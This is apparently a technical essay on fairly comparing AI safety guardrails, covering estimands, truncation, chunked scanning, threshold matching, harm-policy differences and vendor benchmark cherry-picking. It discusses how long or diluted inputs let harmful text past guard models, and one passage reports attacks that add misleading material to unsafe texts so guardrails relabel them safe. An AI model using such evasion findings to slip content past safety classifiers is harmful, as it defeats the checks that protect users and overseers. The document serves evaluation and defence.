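With a hypothetical strategy, the team estimates what would have happened without the event. It could resend the 100 prompts when the service is less busy. If the guardrail then flagged 70 of them, recall would be 88%. ICH wants investigators to describe the imagined scenario precisely, because "without timeouts" could mean a faster service, shorter prompts or a product that waits longer for a response.

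A while-on-treatment strategy uses only what happened before the event. If a guardrail monitors a long conversation and crashes at message 30, the team would record whether it flagged anything in the first 29.

Finally, a principal stratum strategy restricts the population to cases in which the event would not occur with either treatment, such as prompts on which neither guardrail would time out. Drug researchers usually need strong assumptions to identify such a group because they see each patient on only one treatment. Guardrail testers can send every prompt to both products, but they may need several attempts because a prompt that times out once may go through the next time.

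When two guardrails time out on different prompts, the 90% from dividing 810 by 900 fits none of these well, because each guardrail would have its own denominator.

The framework is also spreading beyond drug research. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* applies it to treatments delivered over the internet, where researchers have been slower to adopt it.

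Here are two estimands for the team choosing between IBM's small model and OpenAI's hosted service.

| | As deployed | Harmonized |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments | IBM's model on the team's server, with IBM's sample code and a threshold of 0.5, against OpenAI's service with its own flag. The product retries failed requests once, then lets the text through | The same two classifiers, each with a threshold that flags 1% of safe passages, using only scores for harms that both policies cover |
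| Population | Documents that users will submit in the next three months and that are harmful under the company's policy | Passages of at most 512 tokens from those documents that are harmful under both vendors' policies |
| Variable | Whether the product stops the document | Whether the classifier flags the passage |
| Summary | Difference in recall | Difference in recall |
| Truncation | Treatment policy: the verdict on the remaining text stands for the whole document | Cannot occur, because every passage fits |
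| Timeouts | Treatment policy: the product's final action counts | Hypothetical: the verdict the service would give under light load, found by resending |
| Unreadable verdicts | Treatment policy: the product lets the text through, so the document counts as missed | Composite: the passage counts as missed |

In the as-deployed version, a threat on page five counts against IBM's model even though the model never receives it. In the harmonized version, both classifiers receive the passage containing the threat. Each estimand also needs a companion for the false-positive rate on safe texts, because a guardrail that blocked everything would have perfect recall.

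ICH insists that the question should determine the data and the analysis. A team reverses this order when it runs whatever test is easiest and then looks for a question the test answers.

### Choosing the question after seeing the answer

The main objection to this view is that it gives evaluators too much freedom. If neither design is better in general, a vendor can run both and publish the comparison its product wins. Stating the estimand precisely doesn't prevent this if the vendor writes it after seeing the results.

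If two guardrails are equally good and the vendor of one can choose between two independent comparisons, its product will come out ahead in at least one of them 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²). Two comparisons on the same prompts would be correlated, so the figure would be lower. But every extra threshold, harm policy or timeout rule the vendor can choose from gives it another chance to come out ahead.

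One reply is preregistration, which means publishing the test plan before running the test. ICH expects a trial's protocol to define the primary estimand, the main method of analysis and a check on its assumptions. The final report should mark each analysis as planned in advance, added while the investigators were blinded, or added afterward. It should also give the number of intercurrent events in each group. For guardrails, readers could use those counts to work out how much a different rule for timeouts could change the result.

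Preregistration offers weaker protection here than in medicine. A drug company would struggle to run a large trial in secret, but a guardrail vendor can test two products on a few thousand prompts in an afternoon and then register a comparison it knows it will win. An outside party could prevent this by withholding the prompts until the vendor has registered, or the test could use the following month's traffic. Even then, a vendor whose product accepts long inputs can honestly register a test on long documents, which favors its product.

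A factorial design leaves less room for this. It crosses two or more factors, so the study includes every combination and each case contributes to several comparisons. One trial that Loudon and colleagues use as an example tested ibuprofen, paracetamol and steam for respiratory infections this way in 25 British practices. Guardrail testers can cross the settings, either leaving each one as deployed or making it equal across guardrails.

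Suppose a product could use a hosted guardrail, X, or a local one, Y. Of the threats it judges, X flags 70% at its own threshold and 80% when the thresholds are set to give both guardrails the same false-positive rate. X times out on 10% of requests, and the product lets those through. Y never times out, and it flags 68% of threats at its own threshold and 70% at the matched one. X's lead over Y, in percentage points of recall, is as follows.

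| | Own thresholds | Matched thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts let through | −5 | +2 |
| Failed requests resent | +2 | +10 |

The top left cell is the as-deployed result and the bottom right is the harmonized one, so a single study answers both questions. The other two cells show where the 15-point difference comes from:

10 − (−5) = 7 + 7 + 1

Matching the thresholds alone adds 7 points to X's lead, and so does resending the failed requests alone. Making both changes adds one point more than the sum of their separate effects. This interaction arises because timeouts reduce X's recall by a tenth, which is 8 points from 80% but 7 points from 70%.

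If the testers save every score and note which requests timed out, they can fill the whole grid with one run per guardrail, plus the resent requests. Adding a choice between full documents and equal 512-token inputs doubles the grid to eight cells but takes only one more run per guardrail, because no other setting changes what the guardrails receive.

Testers should still register which cell answers their main question, since a vendor could otherwise advertise whichever of the eight results is most favorable. They should also publish the whole grid. Some cells may be impossible to fill as planned, because some guardrails, such as Llama Guard 3 in Mozilla.ai's library, have no adjustable threshold. If the other guardrail outputs scores, testers can measure Llama Guard's false-positive rate and set the other guardrail's threshold to produce the same rate.

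## Whether truncation belongs to the guardrail

A guardrail that truncates its input at 512 tokens lets through a document with a threat on page five. An as-deployed comparison counts this as a miss, while a harmonized one excludes it. The right choice depends on whether the miss should be attributed to the guardrail or to the test.

### Two guardrails that trade places

Suppose 30% of unsafe texts are long and guardrail A has a short input window. A flags 90% of the unsafe short texts but only 40% of the unsafe long ones, because much of the harm lies beyond its limit. Guardrail B accepts whole texts and flags 80% of both kinds. If a tester cuts the long texts to A's limit, B flags only 35% of the unsafe ones.

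As deployed, the overall recalls are

A: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75

B: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.80

Under the common cut, A's recall is still 0.75, but B's is

B: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.665

So B leads by 5 points as deployed, and A leads by 8.5 points under the common cut. B's lead as deployed splits into two parts:

0.80 − 0.75 = (0.80 − 0.665) + (0.665 − 0.75) = 0.135 − 0.085

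B gains 13.5 points over A from its longer window but loses 8.5 because its guard model detects less of the harm in text that both receive. A's developer should therefore lengthen the window, and B's developer should improve the guard model.

The as-deployed order also depends on q, the share of unsafe texts that are long. A's recall is 0.90 − 0.50q and B's is always 0.80, so they tie at q = 0.20, with A ahead below that share and B ahead above it. Under the common cut, A leads by 0.10 − 0.05q, so it has the higher recall at any share.

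The example assumes that A misses harm in long texts because of truncation, and that B recognizes harm equally well in texts of any length. Recent evidence gives reason to check both assumptions.

### An encoder that stops at 256 tokens

kNNGuard is a guardrail that needs no training. It stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts and scores a new prompt by the labels of the 13 stored ones most similar to it. It measures similarity in two ways. One branch runs the whole prompt through a language model and compares the network's internal state at the last token. The other uses a small sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers and drops everything after 256 tokens. kNNGuard takes the score of the more confident branch, or blends the two if they are about equally confident.

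*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested it with two 4-billion-parameter language models on detecting harmful prompts and on detecting answers that an accompanying passage does not support. In the second task, each input consisted of the passage, the question and the answer, in that order. The question began beyond the encoder's limit in 61% to 66% of medium inputs (257 to 1,000 tokens) and in all long ones (over 1,000). For these inputs, the encoder received neither the question nor the answer.

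On long inputs, the branch that processed everything did little better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. Its average AUC fell from 0.74 on short inputs to 0.55 on long ones for detecting harmful prompts, and from 0.99 to 0.56 for detecting unsupported answers. Ronchetti then tried three repairs, adding the second and third on top of the first. The table gives the average AUC on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens.

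| Setup | Harmful prompts, whole-text branch | Harmful prompts, encoder | Harmful prompts, combined | Unsupported answers, whole-text branch | Unsupported answers, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Separate set of long stored examples | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Also an encoder that accepts the whole text | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
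| Also scoring in windows of about 256 tokens | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

On harmful prompts, the encoder that discarded about three quarters or more of each text beat the branch that received all of it. These prompts were harmful throughout. They could be distinguished from harmless ones about equally well using only the first, middle or last 256 tokens, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.88. The result might not hold for a long text with a single harmful passage, because truncation could remove that passage.

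The encoder failed on unsupported answers mainly because comparing the general content of two texts is too crude a way to check whether an answer follows from a passage. Truncation at 256 tokens was not the main cause. The encoder was near chance (0.51 to 0.52) even on short inputs that fitted entirely, and so was the replacement Ronchetti tried, which accepts 32,768 tokens.

The best combined AUC on long harmful prompts, 0.89, came from a setup that still truncated. Most of the gain came from comparing long prompts with long examples. Switching to an encoder that accepts longer inputs lowered the combined AUC to 0.83, but the new encoder was also a different model, so this doesn't show that the extra text caused the drop. Length also can't explain every drop in the audit. The short stored examples for the second task all came from one of the benchmark's six datasets, so some of the longer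 inputs may have been hard because they were unfamiliar.

### A short limit or the wrong policy

In a side analysis for the study of biology assistants, Mahato had the same problem with IBM's small model. The model scored 1,736 questions paired with the assistants' answers, and 1,042 of these pairs (60%) reached the 512-token limit. One set of questions grouped requests on the same topic, some benign and some dual-use (seeking information that can serve both legitimate research and misuse). A useful guardrail would intervene more often on the dual-use requests, but this one didn't intervene on any request in the set.

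The limit might explain this, but so might the model's policy, because a polite answer about biology rarely contains hate, abuse or profanity. To separate the two explanations, Mahato needed pairs in which the model had received both answers in full.

| Main model | Pairs with both answers truncated | Pairs with one truncated | Pairs with neither truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44 | 3 | 0 |
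| o4-mini | 27 | 20 | 0 |

There were none, and Mahato concluded that the data could not separate the two causes. Still, there is some evidence that the policy was the cause. Across both main models, 43 of the 282 inputs in this set fitted within the limit, and the guardrail flagged none of those either. Some of the 43 were benign, however, so passing them was correct.

Splitting the text would be a better test, and IBM already does this in its own tools. *Hate, Abuse, and Profanity (HAP) Annotation* describes a program that splits each document into sentences, scores each sentence with this same model, and gives the document its highest sentence score. *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a hosted filter for the same kinds of language that also works sentence by sentence. The annotation program processes about 6,160 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, so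 a 3,000-token report would take about half a second.

Whether the 512-token cut happens therefore depends on how a customer runs the model. IBM's short sample code applies it to the whole text, while IBM's document tool cuts only single sentences that exceed the limit. If Mahato's answers went through the document tool and the model still flagged nothing, the cut would not have caused the failure. That seems the likelier outcome, because splitting an answer about biology into sentences does not make any of them abusive.

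### Accepting a long text is not enough

The example's second assumption, that B's recall stays at 80% on long texts, holds for few guard models. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short texts with known labels inside harmless Wikipedia articles and ran 15 guardrails on the results. Recall fell by 50 percentage points on average as the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words. It fell only from 84% to 69% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, but from 86% to almost zero for WildGuard.

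Some of these texts were longer than a guard model's context window, so part of the fall in recall is due to truncation or something close to it. To measure the rest, the researchers filled the same length with copies of the unsafe text. Average recall then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, where the harmful part becomes a smaller share of the text. In another test, on texts of about 8,000 words or more, they restricted six guard models to the harmful part, and recall rose from 48% to 70%.

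With 30% long texts, B needs a recall of at least 63% on them to match A:

(0.75 − 0.70 × 0.80) / 0.30 ≈ 0.63

A drop of 17 points from B's 80% would cancel its advantage, and most of the guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested lost far more than that on the longest inputs. A buyer who chooses B for its specified length limit could get a guard model that accepts long text but classifies it poorly.

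Splitting the text helps with dilution as well as truncation. Chen and colleagues first ran each guard model on the whole text. If the model raised no flag, they usually divided the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole text if any chunk was unsafe. The table gives F1 scores averaged over all lengths.

| Guard model | Whole text | With chunks |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
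| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict labels | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 0.48 | 0.80 |

PolyGuard led Nemotron Guard V3 by 27 points on whole texts, but the lead practically disappeared when the texts were split into chunks. The models' weights were the same in both cases, so a buyer who can split texts would see a very different ranking from one who can't.

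Along with this gain, the average false-positive rate rose from 17% to 29%, and the guard models processed up to 2.9 times as many tokens. Small chunks especially increase the risk of false positives. When the researchers always used 64-word chunks, a text of 32,768 words became 512 chunks, and the guard models flagged 75% of safe texts of that length. With 512-word chunks, they flagged 35%. The false-positive rate could be higher on ordinary documents, because the researchers had already removed filler passages that any of several guardrails flagged.

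### Overlapping windows

Splitting text into end-to-end chunks can cut a harmful passage in two. Overlapping windows avoid this because each window starts before the previous one ends, and *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends them for long inputs. The guard model classifies each window separately, and one unsafe window is enough to flag the whole text.

For a text of L tokens, a window of W tokens and a step (or stride) of S tokens, the number of windows is

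n = 1 + ⌈(L − W) / S⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a 10,000-token text, a window of 4,096 and a stride of 2,048, this gives four passes through the guard model. Truncation would take one, and chunks without overlap would take three. In return for the fourth pass, every passage of up to W − S = 2,048 tokens is complete in at least one window.

Window size also involves a trade-off. HaloGuard's training inputs were at most 1,200 tokens long, so a 4,096-token window is much longer than anything in its training. A 1,024-token window with a stride of 512 would be closer to the training data but would need 19 passes instead of four. The model would process only about a fifth more text in total, because each pass is much shorter, but every additional pass would be another chance for a false alarm.

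Because of the delay, *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes the method mainly for asynchronous monitoring, which runs alongside the product without holding up the answer. A company can use such a check to find abuse and close accounts, but the user may already have the answer by then. An as-deployed test of blocking should therefore count only what the guardrail's immediate check catches. Any arrangement of windows may also miss a text whose parts are harmful only in combination, if those parts are too far apart to fit in one window.

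### What settles it for a given buyer

A buyer needs to know two things: how long its own texts are, and whether it can change the limit.

For ordinary chat, comparing guardrails as deployed or under harmonized conditions would probably produce nearly the same ranking. *Denoising Surface* (2026) reports that the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, have a median length of 42 tokens and a mean of 100, so nearly all such prompts would probably fit within a 512-token limit.

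At the other extreme, AI agents send very long inputs because they resend their instructions, files and earlier steps with each request. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) analyzed 11.69 million requests on a large platform for agents and found a median input of 70,026 tokens, with a tenth of inputs longer than about 229,000. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) found a median between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens in another sample of about 2.2 million requests. On mixed platforms, *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found inputs from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, in a pattern that differed between models.

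But a guardrail may not need to check all of a long request, because most of an agent's input repeats what it sent before. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that once Claude's existing context passed 32,000 tokens, the median step added between about 760 and 950 tokens. A guardrail that checks only new text could handle most of those steps with an 8,000-token window, though a 512-token limit would still truncate more than half of them. Steps with almost no earlier context added a median of 78,400 tokens, so the product would need another method for those. A guardrail that checks only new text would also miss earlier steps that might make that text harmful.

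The 20% threshold in the example refers to unsafe texts, which may be longer or shorter than the rest of the traffic. A buyer can start with the text lengths in its logs, but should assume a higher share of long texts if it expects deliberate attacks.

If long texts are common and the buyer has to take guardrail A as it comes, the misses belong to the guardrail, and the as-deployed result is the right one to use. If the buyer's engineers can split the text, the relevant competitor is A with splitting. With 30% long texts, A would draw level with B once splitting raised its recall on them from 40% to about 57%:

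(0.80 − 0.70 × 0.90) / 0.30 ≈ 0.57

If A flags 90% of the harm it receives, it could easily exceed that, even after the buyer raises the threshold to limit false positives. The common cut would then have identified the better guardrail, even though it tested B in a condition no buyer would choose. Before choosing A over B, the buyer should still run A with the splitting code and threshold it would install, and measure the delay and false-positive rate on its own long documents.

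## Whether rankings survive common thresholds, labels and policies

Two guard models can differ in recall on the same text because one flags more readily. A ranking is evidence that one model recognizes harm better than another only if it would hold when both models flagged text equally readily.

### From tenth place to first

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 texts, of which 43,393 (54.7%) were unsafe. It ranked the models by recall, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first with a recall of 83.97%, far ahead of larger models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which came thirteenth with 24.86%.

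Qwen3Guard's rank depends on the researchers' decision to count its "controversial" label as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have been 46.75% and it would have ranked tenth. They report both figures and defend their choice partly by noting that it raises F1 from 0.61 to 0.76. But flagging all 79,331 texts would give an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 models achieved, so F1 does little here to penalize a model that flags too much.

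The false-positive rate is more useful, and it follows from the published figures. If r is recall, p is precision and s is the share of unsafe texts, the earlier formula for precision can be rearranged to give

f = r × (1 − p)/p × s/(1 − s)

For Qwen3Guard with "controversial" as unsafe, for Qwen3Guard with "controversial" as safe, and for gpt-oss-safeguard, this gives

0.8397 × (0.3121 / 0.6879) × (0.547 / 0.453) ≈ 0.460

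0.4675 × (0.1088 / 0.8912) × (0.547 / 0.453) ≈ 0.069

0.2486 × (0.1932 / 0.8068) × (0.547 / 0.453) ≈ 0.072

(A chart in the paper implies about 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard, but that chart contradicts the published recall and precision for several models. The paper's AUC figures and its separate results for each data source both agree with 7%.)

| Guard model | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
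|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" as unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46.0% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33.2% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" as safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | 6.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7.2% |

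At a false-positive rate of about 7%, Qwen3Guard flags 46.75% of the unsafe texts and gpt-oss-safeguard flags 24.86%. Training larger models to flag less, which Harsh and colleagues suggest may be why they do worse, cannot explain this gap because the two models flag safe texts about equally often. When "controversial" counts as safe, Qwen3Guard also has higher recall and fewer false positives than ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. Its advantage over all three models on this test therefore holds whether "controversial" counts as safe or unsafe.

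Its lead over NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety is much less secure. With "controversial" as unsafe, Qwen3Guard catches 7 points more of the unsafe texts but flags 15 points more of the safe ones. To compare the two at Nemotron's false-positive rate, imagine a product that blocks everything Qwen3Guard labels unsafe and a random 62.2% of what it labels controversial. The product's false-positive rate and recall would be

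6.9% + 0.622 × (46.0% − 6.9%) ≈ 31.2%

46.75% + 0.622 × (83.97% − 46.75%) ≈ 69.9%

That recall is 7 points below Nemotron's. A threshold on Qwen3Guard's own probabilities would probably do better than choosing at random, but it would have to raise recall by those 7 points to match Nemotron. So the test gives no good reason to think that Qwen3Guard is better than Nemotron at telling harmful text from harmless text.

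### Which texts count as safe

All 35,938 safe texts came from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts. Harsh and colleagues labeled a text unsafe if its highest score from Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, was above 0.5. More than half of the safe texts (19,519) were borderline, scoring between 0.4 and 0.5. Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate of 46% on these texts does not mean that it would flag 46% of ordinary requests.

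The researchers also tried other cut-offs for the labels. If only texts that score 0.3 or less count as safe, the implied false-positive rate is about 25% for Qwen3Guard, 9% for Nemotron Safety and 3% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall at every cut-off, which the researchers present as evidence that the ranking is stable. But changing the cut-off changes only the labels, not each guard model's threshold for flagging a text. A model that flags more texts than the others will tend to have the highest recall under any labels, so this check cannot show whether Qwen3Guard ranked first because it recognizes harm better or because it flags more texts.

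Some labels may also depend on words that the guard models never received. Each score averages the toxicity of a prompt and of the text that followed it, but the researchers describe their test as covering only prompts.

Results on ordinary traffic are less alarming. *PGuard* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba on a guardrail that uses the main model's internal state, gives the share of harmless queries that several rivals flagged. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, with "controversial" counted as unsafe, flagged 13.0% of harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, while WildGuard flagged 5.5%. The order was reversed on Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, where Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4% and WildGuard 0.6%. Guardrails with similar false-positive rates on one kind of harmless text may therefore have very different rates on another.

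Whether to favor recall, as Harsh and colleagues do, also depends on the product. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails adapted to a local language context, reports from deployment experience that false positives can substantially worsen the user experience and raise maintenance costs. A crisis hotline might accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, but a writing assistant that blocked one in eight harmless requests would soon lose its users.

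### Stricter and looser definitions of harm

Changing the definition of "unsafe" can reorder guard models even on the same dataset. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with 2,000 prompts graded on five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. A language model proposed the grades, and trained annotators checked and corrected them. *FlexGuard* scores the same guard models under three definitions. The strict one counts everything above benign as unsafe, the moderate one also allows low-severity prompts, and the loose one counts only the top two levels as unsafe.

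Each model ran once with its default labels and again with a threshold tuned to each definition on separate examples. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. Qwen3Guard's default here counts "controversial" as unsafe.

| Guard model | Strict, default | Moderate, default | Loose, default | Strict, tuned | Moderate, tuned | Loose, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
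| BingoGuard 8B | 81.0 | 79.1 | 67.1 | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 79.0 | 74.8 | 60.0 | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |

With default labels, Qwen3Guard ranks first of the four under the strict definition and last under the loose one. With tuned thresholds, it ranks second under the loose definition, behind BingoGuard, and first under the other two. Its label rule therefore caused most of its fall in the ranking, but the order still depends on the definition after tuning.

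The tuning is possible because a generative guard model computes scores even when it outputs only a word. Anyone who runs the open weights can read the model's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" where it outputs its verdict, and convert them into a probability with the same formula that IBM's small model uses. They can then set a threshold for Llama Guard 3, which has none in Mozilla.ai's library.

But tuning for the highest F1 can select a threshold that flags every prompt. This almost certainly happened to Llama Guard 3 under the strict definition. Half the prompts are unsafe under that definition, so flagging everything would score 66.7, which is exactly what the tuned model scored. A limit on the false-positive rate would have ruled out that threshold. A threshold that works on the tuning examples may also fail on new ones, since BingoGuard's score under the moderate definition fell by more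 than 6 points after tuning.

A developer can gain an advantage by choosing the label rule separately for each benchmark. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), written by the model's own developers, gives two scores for each of seven sets of English prompts, one counting the label "controversial" as unsafe and the other counting it as safe. Its average uses the better score from each set. The 8-billion-parameter model then averages 90.0, ahead of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B at 87.0. With one rule for all seven sets, it would average 86.2 or 86.3 and fall just behind. The developers mark which scores they used, and a customer who knows its own policy can pick the better rule. But only Qwen3Guard had a choice of two scores in this comparison, whereas the OLMES standard for language models let every model use the better of two formats.

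*PGuard* instead put Qwen3Guard at a disadvantage. It always counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe and left most other rivals at their defaults, but calibrated thresholds for its own models. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, *PGuard* reports F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.75 for its own models and 0.64 for the generative Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard's developers report 0.83 on ToxicChat when "controversial" counts as safe, so the PGuard models would probably lose their lead on that dataset if *PGuard* had used the same rule.

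### Vendor templates and a tester's policy

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combined the two designs in June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models in the test, covers 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. The models fall into four groups:

- Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models and OpenAI's moderation service ran with their own chat template or interface and no added instructions.
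- WildGuard and other Nemotron models ran with the prompt published in their documentation.
- gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, which accept a written policy, received one from Artificial Analysis.
- OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, which have no template for this task, received a short instruction to act as classifiers.

| Setting | What Artificial Analysis did | Design |
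|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Gave every model the same prompts, with no response to judge | Harmonized |
| Randomness | Set it to zero wherever the model allowed | Harmonized |
| Final score | Averaged F1 over the three datasets with equal weight | Harmonized |
| Template | Used the vendor's own where one existed | As deployed |
| Operating point | Kept each model's own verdict | As deployed |
| Harm policy | Kept built-in policies and wrote the others | Mixed |
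| Hosting | Ran open models on its own servers and called OpenAI's over the internet | Mixed |

Most of these choices suit a company that wants to know how the models perform when used as documented. They are less suited to deciding which model recognizes harm best, because the models run at different operating points. It is also unclear from the method description whether Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts count as safe or unsafe. In the other benchmark, that choice moved the smaller version of Qwen3Guard from tenth to first.

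The written policies also differed in detail. The one for gpt-oss-safeguard defines its terms and includes six worked examples, while Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma each received a short description. Only Granite Guardian's policy mentions jailbreak attempts. The gpt-oss-safeguard policy gives a "steamy romance scene between two consenting adults" as an example of safe content. If a dataset's annotators had labeled a similar request toxic, the model would be marked wrong for following its policy. Artificial Analysis kept each policy the same across the datasets and published the text, so another tester could rewrite the policies and measure how much the scores change.

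Average F1 also depends on the share of toxic prompts in each dataset. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, compared with 44% in XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words. If a guardrail with 80% recall cut its false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, its F1 score would rise by 18 points on ToxicChat but only 2 on XSTest. The average therefore rewards a lower false-positive rate mainly through ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis also plots recall against the share of safe prompts allowed, which is a better guide for buyers. Models that allow about the same share of safe prompts are already matched on false positives, so a buyer can compare their recall directly.

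### Someone else's policy

A common threshold does not help when guardrails are built to detect different things. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, the small classifier EthicalEye caught 92% of the profanity but 19% of the violence, while Llama Guard 4 caught 12% of the profanity and 81% of the violence. Which one ranks higher depends on how much importance a company places on profanity. Harsh and colleagues also included PoliteGuard, an Intel model that detects rudeness, and counted its "impolite" label as unsafe.

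In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails against more than 150 published policies, including the European Union's AI Act. They used a language model to extract rules from each policy and had models with few safeguards write texts that broke the rules. They then made a safe version of each text by reversing its intent with as few changes as possible. The table gives F1 and recall, both out of 100, for some of the guardrails in three areas.

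| Guardrail | EU AI Act, F1 | EU AI Act, recall | Social messaging, F1 | Social messaging, recall | Cybersecurity, F1 | Cybersecurity, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 67.9 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| MDJudge 2 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 73.7 | 72.4 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| WildGuard | 56.6 | 72.7 | 76.0 | 85.1 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation model | 10.1 | 8.9 | 22.0 | 14.7 | 59.1 | 46.9 |
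| Llama Guard 4 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 62.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 | 75.9 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 2.5 | 1.3 | 20.2 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Half the texts are unsafe, so flagging everything would again score 66.7. On the EU AI Act, only Granite Guardian (3B) beat that, by about a point.

Llama Guard 4 scored 5.3 on the Act but 83.5 on cybersecurity, so the low score probably doesn't mean it is a poor guard model in general. The more likely reason is that the Act covers practices such as subliminal manipulation, which a policy about violence or hate leaves out. The Act was also written to regulate what companies do with AI systems, not to classify chat messages, so Kang and colleagues had to interpret it before they could label anything. Policy probably explains less of Azure's result, because Azure scored only 20.2 on social messaging, where the platforms' rules do cover hate and harassment.

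A company that needs to screen for practices banned by the Act should accept the low scores as they are, because the guardrails, as delivered to customers, missed nearly all the violations. But a claim that Azure's guard model is worse than Granite Guardian's at recognizing harm should be based only on categories that both products cover.

Another option is to give every guardrail the same written policy, but this works only for products that accept one, and those products may still follow it poorly. Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard policies written for their harm categories, and it still had the second-lowest recall of the 14 models.

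Kang and colleagues also report attack success rates for five of the stronger guardrails. They took unsafe texts that all five had flagged, added material meant to mislead the guardrails, and counted how often each one changed its verdict to safe. On the EU AI Act texts, the attacks succeeded 32% of the time against WildGuard and 67% of the time against the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, even though Granite Guardian had the higher F1 (63.3, against 56.6 for WildGuard). WildGuard had slightly higher recall and apparently more false alarms, so some of its resistance may come from flagging text more readily, which makes its verdicts harder to change to safe. Repeating the attacks with both models at the same false-positive rate would show how much of the resistance comes from this.

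### When to match and when to keep the defaults

Testers should match guardrails on false-positive rate when the claim is about the guard model itself, or when the customer will set the threshold. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's paper on its own detector, reports 98.9% recall and a 4.2% false-positive rate at the detector's natural threshold, but 95.4% recall when false positives are limited to 1%. On recall alone, a hypothetical rival with 97% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would rank below the detector at its natural threshold but above it at the 1% limit, which is the fair comparison.

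The matching should use many harmless texts from the customer's own traffic. If a threshold flags 10 of 1,000 harmless texts, the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. With 100 flags in 10,000 texts, the range is 0.8% to 1.2%. The tester should then check the rate on new texts, because a threshold usually looks a little better on the texts used to choose it. Kang and colleagues avoided measures based on scores partly because nobody had shown that a guard model's probabilities are well calibrated. Matching works without calibrated probabilities, as long as riskier texts tend to get higher scores.

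Defaults are the better choice when the customer cannot change the operating point or will not bother to. The tester should then report recall and the false-positive rate together. If one guardrail is better on both, as Qwen3Guard was against gpt-oss-safeguard with "controversial" as safe, the choice is easy unless cost or speed matters more. If not, the customer has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Write Δr for the extra recall of the guardrail that flags more, Δf for its extra false-positive rate, and s for the share of unsafe requests. That guardrail is worth choosing if

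(cost of a miss) / (cost of a false alarm) > (1 − s) × Δf / (s × Δr)

Take Qwen3Guard, with "controversial" as unsafe, against Nemotron Safety. On the benchmark's own mix of texts, Qwen3Guard is the better choice if a miss costs more than about twice as much as a false alarm. If one request in 100 is unsafe and the rates stay the same, a miss would have to cost about 220 times as much:

(0.99 × 0.148) / (0.01 × 0.067) ≈ 220

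The rates would change, because ordinary requests are much less borderline than the benchmark's safe texts. A company can apply the same formula to the rates from its own traffic.

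## Which component gets the credit for a block

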